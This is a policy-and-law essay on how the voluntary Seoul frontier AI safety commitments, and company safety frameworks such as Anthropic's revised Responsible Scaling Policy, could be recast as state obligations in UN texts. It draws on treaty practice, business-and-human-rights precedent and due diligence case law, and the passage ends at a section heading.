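# Turning voluntary AI company commitments into obligations on states

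## What the companies promised at Seoul and how far they kept it

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary promises by AI companies about how they will handle the most dangerous risks of their most powerful models. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, made them in May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted. Four more companies joined in February 2025. Each company promised to publish a document on severe risks and to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep within limits it had set for itself. The commitments do not bind governments. The United Nations addresses its treaties and resolutions to states, so anyone who wants a UN text to include these promises has to rewrite them as actions by states.

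The commitments define "frontier AI" as general-purpose models and systems that can handle many kinds of task and are at least as capable as today's most advanced models. A model is the trained program, and a system is the product built around it. The threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, so a company that falls behind may have no frontier model, and most of its commitments would then not apply.

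A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will assess severe risks, which levels of risk it will not accept, and what it will do when a model approaches those levels. METR, a non-profit that researches the safety of frontier models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example that September. Anthropic (2026) describes its original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments, under which a model that exceeded a certain level of capability would trigger stricter safeguards.

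OpenAI's framework, one of twelve excerpted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), gives an example of a risk threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry when it can give meaningful help to a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The next threshold, "Critical", is for models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards for these models during development too, whether or not it plans to release them.

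### The three outcomes and eight paragraphs

The full text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes.

The first outcome is that companies effectively identify, assess and manage risks. In paragraph I they promise to assess a frontier model's risks across its whole life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. In paragraph II they promise to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless mitigated, and to monitor how close each model comes to them. They should also explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. In paragraph III they promise to explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or guarding its weights (the numbers a model learns in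 training, which a thief could use to run it). Paragraph IV covers what a company does once a model reaches a threshold, and contains the promise to stop. In paragraph V companies promise to keep investing in their ability to do all this.

The second outcome, accountability, has only paragraph VI, in which companies promise to adhere to the first five paragraphs and to assign staff and resources to doing so. Under the third outcome, transparency, companies promise in paragraph VII to publish how they are implementing the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They should still share with trusted actors what they withhold from the public. Paragraph VIII requires them to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks and the company's adherence to its own framework, so a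 company could comply by explaining that no outsider takes part.

An opening passage adds practices that were already common in 2024, such as red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model do harmful things), cybersecurity, and rewards for outsiders who report flaws. It also sets the next summit, in France, as the deadline for companies to publish their frameworks.

The strongest promise comes at the end of paragraph IV, where companies commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. This is the only commitment in the eight paragraphs to refrain from anything. But each company chooses its own thresholds, runs the tests, and may continue as long as it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below them. The text contains no minimum standard for a threshold, no body to check the assessment and no penalty.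 A company that set its threshold very high could meet the literal terms of the promise without ever stopping development or deployment.

The companies' published frameworks set widely differing risk thresholds. In the excerpts that METR collected, OpenAI compares the help a model gives a would-be attacker with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind measures additional harm relative to a baseline without generative AI. Meta looks at whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model that only matches what rival products already offer could therefore arguably pass Meta's test and fail OpenAI's. Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds and xAI quantitative ones. Cohere concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which mostly fall outside catastrophic risk.

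The text gives governments only a minor role. A company's "home government", meaning the government of the country where it has its headquarters, may evaluate models (paragraph I), advise on thresholds (II) and receive confidential details (VII), in each case "as appropriate", but has no duty to do so. Paragraph II also says that companies' thresholds should "align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". The signatories have therefore accepted in principle that if their home governments agreed on thresholds, their own should match.

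### Who signed, and what governments adopted beside it

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) does not name who drafted them. It says the two governments "secured" the promises from the companies, while South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, credits the companies with establishing them "in collaboration with" both governments. The natural reading is that the companies and governments drafted them together.

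TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* gives the home countries of the original sixteen companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States; Cohere from Canada; Mistral AI from France; Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates; and Zhipu from China. On 7 February 2025, the Friday before the Paris summit, the British government added the chip designer Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, bringing the total to twenty (MLex, 2025). The UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), showed no further additions in June 2026.

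Governments also adopted their own texts at the summit, and the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces them in full. On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed the Seoul Declaration, in which they recognise the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI and, "in this regard, note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The leaders put nothing else in writing about the companies' promises. One paragraph later they "welcome" their own statement of intent on cooperation in safety science, so the choice of the more reserved "note" for the companies' text looks deliberate.

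On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement. It does not mention the company commitments, but it goes further than the Declaration on what governments themselves might do. The ministers recognise their "role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier AI in their own jurisdictions, and an "increasing role" in promoting credible outside evaluations of models developed there that could pose severe risks. Recognising these roles falls short of accepting a duty to fulfil them. The ministers also planned to work out with companies and researchers the point at which risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that companies would set thresholds beyond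 which they would not release a model, and countries would collaborate on thresholds at which risks become severe.

The companies' promises have weak legal status, but they had a wider geographical reach than the governments' statements. China joined neither the leaders' text nor the ministers', though its officials took part in the summit and the Chinese company Zhipu had signed the commitments the day before the ministers met. The United Arab Emirates, home of the signatories G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, joined only the ministers' text. The law firm Freshfields observed in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) that the governments signing most of the summit's statements were generally Western-allied democracies.

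### Who published a framework

Several signatories missed the deadline of the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. On 14 March, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still showed seven companies without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR included neither among the published policies. That leaves eleven of the twenty signatories with a framework, including ten of the original sixteen, and at least one of the eleven frameworks was a draft.

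Companies made little progress after that. A METR comparison from the same month counted twelve frameworks, and the number was still twelve in December 2025. Nvidia was the only company that the March list showed without a framework and METR's December list showed with one. The remaining six had published nothing, and the entries for IBM and Samsung had not changed. So ten months after the deadline, eight of the twenty signatories had not produced a framework, the part of the promise that was easiest to check. MiniMax and 01.AI had signed only days before the Paris summit, which may excuse their missing the February deadline but hardly excuses their having no framework in December. The count would change if any of the eight published a framework during 2026.

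METR records whether a document exists and what it contains, and cautions that listing a policy does not mean endorsing it. The companies did worse on a stricter test by The Midas Project, a group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises. It compared the frameworks with each component of the Seoul text and announced on 19 February 2025 that most of the companies had not met every component (The Midas Project, 2025). Its examples were Mistral, which had no framework, and Meta and xAI, which did.

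METR's December comparison shows where the twelve frameworks fall short. The table sets METR's findings on each element beside the closest paragraph of the Seoul text.

| Element | Seoul paragraph | Frameworks with it (of 12) | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set times for evaluations | I | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capability | I | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
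| Capability thresholds | II | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | III | 11 | Naver |
| Conditions for halting deployment | IV | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | IV | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

Only the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI combine capability thresholds with conditions for halting both deployment and development. Paragraphs II and IV together amount to roughly that combination, so on this measure six of the twenty signatories had put the central promise in writing by the end of 2025. That figure may be slightly too low, because METR counted only capability thresholds, while the Seoul text also lets companies define thresholds by estimates of risk or by deployment setting.

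The biggest developers did more in 2026. In July, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks. It also judged that these frameworks "have weak teeth", because they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority. The updates came as compliance deadlines in the United States and the EU approached, which suggests that the companies were responding to new laws requiring frameworks as well as to their 2024 pledge.

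### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic, one of the six, reversed its position within weeks. Its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was the oldest of all and the model for several others. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep risks at acceptable levels. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which dropped the pledge.

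The new policy replaces the old one's single set of requirements with two sets of measures. The first contains steps that Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do, such as maintaining its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. The second contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

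Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Its working definition of such a model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument about their own. It will then delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

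Anthropic's main reason is competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also said that the thresholds had turned out to be less clear than it expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests are too weak to prove that the risk is high. The company also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and said that no firm could put the safeguards at the higher levels in place alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently doubted whether any single company could slow down without regulators.

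Anthropic's old pledge already had an escape clause, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI. A footnote let the company lower its protections if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. In their view, the real change is the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong protections and could relax them if others lagged behind, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do so or if it has a clear lead.

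They see drawbacks in Anthropic's revision. Breaking a public pledge to pause would have drawn scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while a report in which the company admits to high risk and justifies carrying on will not have the same effect. Other companies may also use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Even so, they side with Anthropic on balance, because they think an honest statement of limits is better than a commitment the company would not follow in practice. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause.

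Whether or not the change was justified, Anthropic was free to make it alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, although it had been easy to get the impression that it was a binding promise. Under the policy's own rules, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes and the board approves them, without any government having a say. In April 2026 Anthropic added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and by 8 July it had issued *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the fourth revision since February.

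The February rewrite may not have broken the Seoul commitments, because the Seoul text allows companies to change their approaches. Under that text, the signatories' approaches to meeting the three outcomes "may evolve" given "the evolving state of the science", and a company that changes its approach will explain the change, with reasons, in public updates. The approaches that may evolve are those "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which include the promise in paragraph IV not to develop or deploy. The three outcomes stay fixed, but they cover only managing risks effectively, accountably and transparently, and a company can claim to do that without ever stopping development or deployment. On this reading, Anthropic did what the text required, since it published its reasons on the same day as the new policy.

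A narrower reading would allow a change only in response to developments in science. Anthropic's point about ambiguous tests would meet that standard, but its main argument, about competitors, would not. However, the text contains no procedure for the British or South Korean government, or another signatory, to insist on this reading.

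## Why UN texts address states, and the ways they can reach a company

The Seoul text gives governments no way to insist that a company keep its promise. A UN text could create one, but mostly indirectly, because the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, allows only states to be members. Companies cannot vote there or become parties to its treaties.

### Whom a text addresses and whether it binds

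A treaty binds the states that consent to it, usually by signing it and then ratifying it at home. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a state that has not joined a treaty has no obligations under it unless it accepts them. A treaty on AI would normally affect companies such as OpenAI or Zhipu only indirectly, when their governments carried it out by passing laws, issuing licences or sending inspectors.

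States can use a treaty to make a private party liable. A 1969 convention on oil pollution, for example, makes a tanker's owner liable for the damage from a spill, though victims still bring their claims in the national courts of states that joined. States could write duties for AI developers into a treaty in the same way, but they have rarely wanted to do this for companies.

Most UN texts are not treaties. The General Assembly, where all 193 members vote, mainly adopts resolutions, which can settle the UN's internal affairs, such as its budget, but are otherwise only recommendations. The Security Council can make decisions that bind every member, though it too normally directs them at states. Any of its five permanent members can veto a decision, and two of them, the United States and China, are home to fourteen of the twenty Seoul signatories.

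People who call for binding rules on AI companies often confuse whom a text addresses with whether it binds. A treaty requiring governments to license AI developers and a General Assembly resolution recommending that they do so would both address states, but only the treaty would bind them. A text can also address companies without binding them, as the Seoul commitments do.

Negotiators on autonomous weapons are treating the question of whether an instrument will be binding separately from the question of whom it will address. In November 2026 the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on weapons that can select and attack targets without a human decision, but they did not agree that it would be binding. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026),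 a group of government experts will develop the text and recommend its legal status. The instrument will address states either way, even though private firms build many of these weapons. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. That majority could not settle the matter, because Assembly resolutions are only recommendations and the convention's members decide by consensus.

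### How the UN has tried to reach companies

In 2003 a group of UN experts tried to put duties on companies directly by drafting the *Norms on the Responsibilities of Transnational Corporations and Other Business Enterprises*. The draft uses "shall" for companies' duties, as a treaty does for those of its parties. Companies "shall not use forced or compulsory labour", and they must pay reparation to people they harm by failing to comply. Each company would also adopt internal rules that put the Norms into practice and report on them periodically, which is close to what the Seoul signatories later promised to do with their safety frameworks. The Norms went further by also subjecting companies to UN monitoring.

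The experts sat on a sub-commission of the Commission on Human Rights, then the UN's main human rights body, whose members were states. They approved the Norms unanimously on 13 August 2003 and sent them to the Commission for adoption, according to China Labour Bulletin's *Sub-Commission on the Promotion and Protection of Human Rights* (2003). The Norms used the word "shall", as laws do, but only states could make them law, and the Commission did not adopt them. In April 2004 it declared that it had not asked for the draft, that the draft had no legal standing, and that the experts should not monitor anyone under it.

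Business groups had lobbied hard against the Norms, and some objections were substantive. The Norms obliged companies to "promote, secure the fulfilment of, respect, ensure respect of and protect" human rights within their "spheres of activity and influence". The same paragraph gave states almost identical duties. John Ruggie, the Harvard political scientist whom the UN appointed in 2005 to find a way forward, argued that this would blur who was responsible for what and let governments and companies blame each other.

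Ruggie proposed different tasks for states and companies. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) give states a duty to protect people from human rights abuse by businesses, and companies a responsibility to respect human rights. A third part covers remedies for victims. The Human Rights Council, which had replaced the Commission, endorsed the principles in June 2011.

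Under Principle 1 of the Guiding Principles, states "must" protect against abuse by businesses within their territory or jurisdiction, through laws, investigation and punishment. The word is "must" because states already owe this duty under human rights law. The Guiding Principles expressly create no new legal obligations. They describe the duty as a "standard of conduct", so a company's abuse puts the state in breach only if the state failed to take appropriate steps, or if the law treats the company's act as the state's own.

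In 2011, human rights law did not generally require states to regulate what their companies did abroad, though it did not generally forbid them to either. This gap in the duty matters for AI because a developer can release a model in one country and users can cause harm with it in another. A text on frontier AI would therefore have to address the gap explicitly.

The UN Guiding Principles use the word "should" for companies. A company should adopt a human rights policy, look for harms it may cause or contribute to, act to prevent them, and help to put right those that occur. The introductory guide *The UN Guiding Principles* notes that this responsibility covers all internationally recognised human rights. It applies even where a government fails to meet its own duties, but the principles themselves set no penalty for a company that ignores it. Any legal consequences come from national law.

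Some states have since passed such laws, including Germany in 2021, and the EU adopted a directive in 2024. According to taz's *Menschenrechte in der Wirtschaft*, the voluntary principles led to national laws of this kind. They have had less effect on companies' own promises, especially those that could cost money. ABC Color's *Alto comisionado de la ONU reclama que se obligue a empresas* (2026) reported that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, cited OECD figures in November 2026 showing that about 70% of large companies publicly commit to responsible conduct but only 10% commit to providing remedies for harm they cause.

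The UN took the same approach to technology companies in 2024. The General Assembly adopted the *Global Digital Compact* without a vote, as an annex to the wider Pact for the Future. Euronews (2024) described the Compact as committing the world's key players to discuss how to govern AI and the responsibilities of technology companies. The "we" in the text refers to governments. They recognise that emerging technologies bring "new risks for humanity", make commitments of their own, and "call on the private sector to apply" the Guiding Principles. They also call on technology companies and developers to counter harms from AI-generated content, for instance by building safeguards into model training, and to tell the public what they are doing.

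This is probably as close as the General Assembly has come to asking AI developers for something like a safety framework. But the Compact's provisions are much less demanding than the Seoul text's, with no thresholds for severe risk and no request to stop developing a model. A company can ignore the Compact without breaking the law or any promise of its own.

### The treaty that would bind states

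In 2014, Ecuador and South Africa, which wanted more than voluntary principles, persuaded the Human Rights Council to open negotiations on a binding treaty on business and human rights. The treaty would hold companies to account through governments. An outline that the chair of the talks circulated in 2017 included obligations for companies themselves, but the first full draft, in 2018, put the duties on states instead. The treaty now under discussion would oblige the states that join it to ensure that companies respect human rights along their supply chains.

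Moving the duties to states has not produced an agreement. Sixty-three states took part in the October 2025 session, according to CIDSE's *11th Session of the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025). CIDSE, a network of Catholic development organisations that campaigns for the treaty, saw this as a significant advance. The 35 states that met the following May to discuss the preamble and definitions were still divided, according to Franciscans International's *UN prepares to continue negotiations on new treaty for transnational corporations*. In October 2026 negotiators met for a week and agreed only on a new timetable, under which the next draft is due in February 2027.

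Several of the disputes that taz describes would come up again in talks on AI:

- **Which companies the treaty covers.** China, South Africa, Saudi Arabia and others want it to cover only transnational companies. The EU, the United Kingdom and Brazil are among those that want it to cover all companies. In taz's account, China and the Gulf states hope to shield their state-owned firms. A similar limit in an AI treaty could exempt a developer that worked only in its home market.
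- **Where victims can sue.** Some states would allow claims only where the harm happened, and others would also allow them where the company has its headquarters. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in two countries, so people harmed elsewhere would have a strong interest in the answer.
- **Which treaty prevails.** States disagree over whether agreements that protect foreign investors should outrank the new treaty when the two conflict.

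The United States has left the talks. The EU attends and makes statements but does not formally negotiate, according to Celia Sudhoff, who followed the October session for the Global Policy Forum Europe. A European Commission spokesman told the newspaper that the EU was taking part constructively. Britain told the 2025 session that it remained committed to implementing the Guiding Principles (*UK Statement for the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations*). CIDSE, which supports the treaty, urged negotiators in October 2026 to put substance before speed, because it thought the work so far had not dealt adequately with victims' access to justice or companies' global supply chains (CIDSE 2026).

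Whom a text addresses explains only part of the difficulty. The Norms failed partly because they put duties on companies, but the human rights treaty puts them on states and has still taken twelve years. AI negotiators could avoid some of the treaty's problems by covering only a few developers and a short list of severe risks, rather than whole supply chains and a wide range of rights. They would still need the cooperation of the United States, which has left the negotiations on the human rights treaty.

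### Paragraph IV written four ways

In Seoul paragraph IV, companies promise to hold back a model if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. This promise is a good test of what happens to such commitments in a UN text. The four drafts below are illustrations and do not come from any proposal. All four address the same hypothetical case, in which a developer's tests show that a new model exceeds the company's own threshold for help with biological weapons. Its engineers cannot fix the problem, and the company releases the model anyway.

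The simplest rewriting keeps the company as the addressee.

An illustrative clause addressed to the company could read: "A frontier AI developer shall not develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the model's severe risks below the thresholds in its safety framework."

Here the developer is in breach, but it is unclear who could complain. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, hears cases only between states, and the UN's human rights committees consider complaints against states. Governments would have to create a new body to hear complaints, as the Norms proposed doing for monitoring, or agree that their national courts would apply the rule. The word "shall" in a General Assembly resolution would not legally bind the company, and governments would probably replace it with "calls on".

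This draft keeps almost all of the promise's content, including its main weakness, that the developer sets its own threshold, but it doesn't depend on the company's consent. The Seoul signatories chose to make the promise, so critics can accuse them of breaking their word. A developer that never signed could answer that it had agreed to nothing, but the draft covers that developer too, which the Seoul text does not.

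The second version makes the state responsible for controlling the developer.

A clause giving states a duty to regulate could read, "Each state shall require frontier AI developers under its jurisdiction to set thresholds for severe risks, and shall take reasonable measures to prevent them from developing or deploying a model whose risks they cannot keep below those thresholds."

In the imaginary case, the developer would break a national law if its government had passed one. The state would breach the international text only if it had no such law or had made no reasonable effort to enforce it. If the developer had hidden its test results from a competent regulator, the state might have met its duty even though the dangerous model was already in use. Drafters could close this gap by requiring each state to "ensure that no developer" releases such a model. The state would then be responsible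 for the result, which governments would be much less likely to accept.

If the text were a treaty, other states that had joined it could complain through whatever procedure it provided, but if it were a resolution, other states could only criticise. Within the country, the regulator could act against the company, and people affected might be able to sue, depending on national law.

The main drawback of replacing a company's promise with a state's duty is narrower reach. The promise applies wherever the company works, while the duty covers only developers under the state's jurisdiction, and only if the state has joined. A single promise would also become a set of national laws, which could define intolerable risk differently. And someone has to decide which state is responsible when a company has its headquarters in one country and trains its models in another. The Seoul text, archived by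 AGORA, uses the location of the headquarters, but the state where the data centre is located may be better placed to stop the training.

In return, the rule would no longer depend on the company's willingness to keep it, because a company's board cannot repeal a national law. The law would also bind competitors in the same country, which partly answers Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, but it would not bind competitors in countries that had not joined.

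The third version asks the state only for information.

> *Illustration of a state's duty to report.* Each state shall report every year on the risk thresholds that frontier AI developers under its jurisdiction have set, any model that exceeded them, and how the developer responded.

Only the state can breach this duty, by reporting late, leaving out what it knows or failing to report at all. If a developer released a model above its own threshold and its government reported this truthfully, the government would have done everything the text required. Other governments and the international body that received the report could ask questions, but under this text they could complain only about the report. They would need other grounds to object to the release.

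This draft no longer contains the prohibition, only a way to find out about violations. That may still be useful, since outsiders today depend largely on the company to learn that a model has exceeded a threshold. But a government can report only what it knows, and the Seoul text allows companies to withhold confidential details. A state that took this duty seriously would therefore need a domestic law requiring developers to hand over their test results, which would take some of the same powers as the duty to regulate.

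The fourth version leaves the promise with the companies.

> For illustration, a resolution could recognize the pledge in these words: "The General Assembly welcomes the promise by signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to hold back models whose severe risks they cannot keep below their own thresholds, and invites other developers to make the same promise."

Nobody can breach this text, because it requires nothing of anyone. The developer in the imaginary case would break its own pledge, as it would today. Governments, journalists and campaigners could say so and add that the whole Assembly had welcomed the pledge, which might make the breach more embarrassing, but they would have nowhere to lodge a formal complaint. States might also argue over the verb "welcome", and governments that wanted to keep their distance could insist on "note", the word in the Seoul Declaration.

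This version preserves the company's consent and leaves its promise unchanged, so the company can still choose its thresholds and revise its approach. If the Assembly had adopted such a resolution in 2025, Anthropic could still have dropped the pledge from its policy in February 2026 without consulting any of the states that voted for the resolution.

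## Whether states already owe a duty to control AI developers

General international law may already require states to control the AI developers on their territory, even without an international agreement on AI. If so, conversion (rewriting the companies' promises so that a state must act) would mainly spell out an existing duty, which states would owe even if they did not join the new agreement. Otherwise, conversion would create the duty, and only for states that consented. The law seems to lie somewhere between these two possibilities. States must take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not seriously harm other states, but no international court has applied this duty to AI, and it has no rules on safety frameworks, risk thresholds or when a developer must stop.

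### When a company's act counts as the state's

A state is responsible under international law when an act or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice relies on them. Many of the articles reflect customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law.

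Attribution is the rule that decides when an act counts as the act of a state. A private company's conduct normally does not. Under the articles, an AI laboratory's act would count as the state's mainly in these situations:

- The laboratory is part of the government, as a military research centre would be (Article 4).
- A law gives the laboratory governmental powers, and it is using them (Article 5).
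- The laboratory acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control (Article 8).
- The state acknowledges the act and adopts it as its own (Article 11).

A government does not become responsible for everything a company does merely by registering, taxing or licensing it, buying its products, or even owning it. Among the Seoul signatories, the most likely exception is the Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to an Abu Dhabi government research council.

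The Court applies a strict test for control. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua. But it did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because the evidence did not show that the US government had effective control of the operations in which the abuses happened. By that standard, a government that funds a laboratory and uses its models would not be responsible for a release it had not ordered.

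A state can still be responsible for its own failure to act. In the case over the 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, the International Court of Justice did not treat the militants' initial attack as Iran's act, but it held that Iran had breached its duty to protect the embassy. The occupation became Iran's act later, once the country's leaders approved it. For AI developers, failure to act is the more promising basis for state responsibility, because nobody has to show that the government was behind the company's decision.

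### How courts built the duty of due diligence

Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable measures to stop those under its jurisdiction from causing serious harm, though the state need not guarantee the result. The usual starting point is the Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada, which ended in 1941. Fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia had damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. The tribunal held that a state may not permit its territory to be used in a way that causes such damage in another state, if the injury is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. It awarded damages against Canada and imposed limits on the smelter. The award has a weakness as a precedent on due diligence, because Canada had already agreed to pay for earlier damage and the tribunal did not examine how careful Canada had been.

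The Corfu Channel case of 1949 added a requirement of knowledge. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The Court did not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The Court said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. It also refused to presume that a state knows about everything that happens on territory it controls.

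In the Pulp Mills case of 2010, Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two mills on the river between them. The Court found that Uruguay had failed to inform Argentina properly, as a treaty between them required, but had not breached its duties to prevent pollution. It explained that due diligence requires a state to pass suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and supervise operators, including private ones. A country that passed an AI safety law but never checked whether developers obeyed it would fall short of this standard.

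The Court gave a fuller account in its climate opinion of 23 July 2025, requested by the General Assembly and reproduced in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). An advisory opinion carries great weight as a statement of the law, but it does not bind states as a judgment binds the parties to a case. The Court confirmed that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm is a duty of due diligence. States must, to the best of their ability, take appropriate and, if necessary, precautionary measures. They must take account of science and of relevant international rules and standards, assess risks, and notify and consult other states where appropriate. How much a state must do depends partly on its capabilities.

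The Court also applied this duty to the regulation of private business. A state may be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. The wrongful act is the state's failure, so the company's emissions need not be attributable to the state. The law firm HSF Kramer's *Defining state obligations in a warming world* concludes that the opinion affects companies both through regulation and through a greater risk of litigation.

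If "emissions" in the opinion could be replaced with "dangerous AI models", states would already have a duty to regulate frontier developers. The opinion gives some support for this, because it derives the environmental duty from a general "no harm principle" and cites Corfu Channel, a case about mines. The Court also rejected some states' argument that the duty covers only direct harm from one country to another.

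But the Court was writing about the environment, where it had unusually strong science and law to rely on. It called the standard of due diligence for the climate "stringent" after finding, on evidence from the UN's climate science panel, that the risk was "indisputably established". Several treaties also set out what states must do about emissions. Governments have no comparable scientific consensus or body of treaties on catastrophic risk from AI. It is also difficult to identify which state should have acted. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, warned that it may be impossible to link a harmful AI system to any particular jurisdiction. This is a smaller problem for today's largest developers, whose headquarters are known, than for a model that anyone can download and alter.

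### The argument from precaution and the right to life

Three law professors in Hong Kong have argued that states must already regulate AI against the risk of human extinction. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, combine a principle from environmental law with human rights law. Their argument is about the duties of governments, and it has four premises:

1. Advanced AI might cause human extinction. Nobody knows how likely this is, but the harm would be so great that states cannot ignore it.
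2. The precautionary principle requires states to act against serious or irreversible threats before the science is certain. It is a general principle of international law and extends beyond the environment to dangerous technologies.
3. The right to life requires states to protect people from threats to their lives, including threats from private companies. The danger need not be imminent, and the people in danger may live in another country.
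4. The right to life must protect people in practice, which is impossible if governments wait for proof of a threat that could kill everyone. The duty to protect life therefore includes a duty of precaution.

From these premises they conclude that states have a positive obligation to regulate AI development. They bring in human rights law partly because human rights bodies already hear complaints about the right to life, whereas a claimant might struggle to find an international court with the power to enforce precaution alone.

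#### Whether the threat is foreseeable

The argument depends on how much evidence of a threat the law requires. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to someone's life. Extinction from AI would not meet that test today. Druzin and his co-authors prefer the test in General Comment 36, which covers "reasonably foreseeable threats" even if nobody dies. The comment is a statement on the right to life by the UN Human Rights Committee, whose independent experts monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty containing that right.

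The cases that Druzin and colleagues cite give this broader test too little support. They use *Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which Torres Strait islanders complained that rising seas could make their islands uninhabitable in ten to fifteen years, to show that a threat can lie in the future. But the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because that period left Australia time to protect the islanders. They also cite *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), in which the European Court held that states must regulate dangerous activities. In that case, an expert report had warned the authorities of the danger of a methane explosion at a rubbish tip two years before one killed people there. Experts on AI, by contrast, disagree about whether the danger of extinction exists.

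Foreseeability is easier to show for less extreme harms. When developers publish thresholds such as OpenAI's for help with biological threats, governments can hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable. A duty based on such risks would have stronger evidence behind it than one based on the risk of extinction, and it would cover much of what the Seoul commitments address.

#### Whether precaution is law

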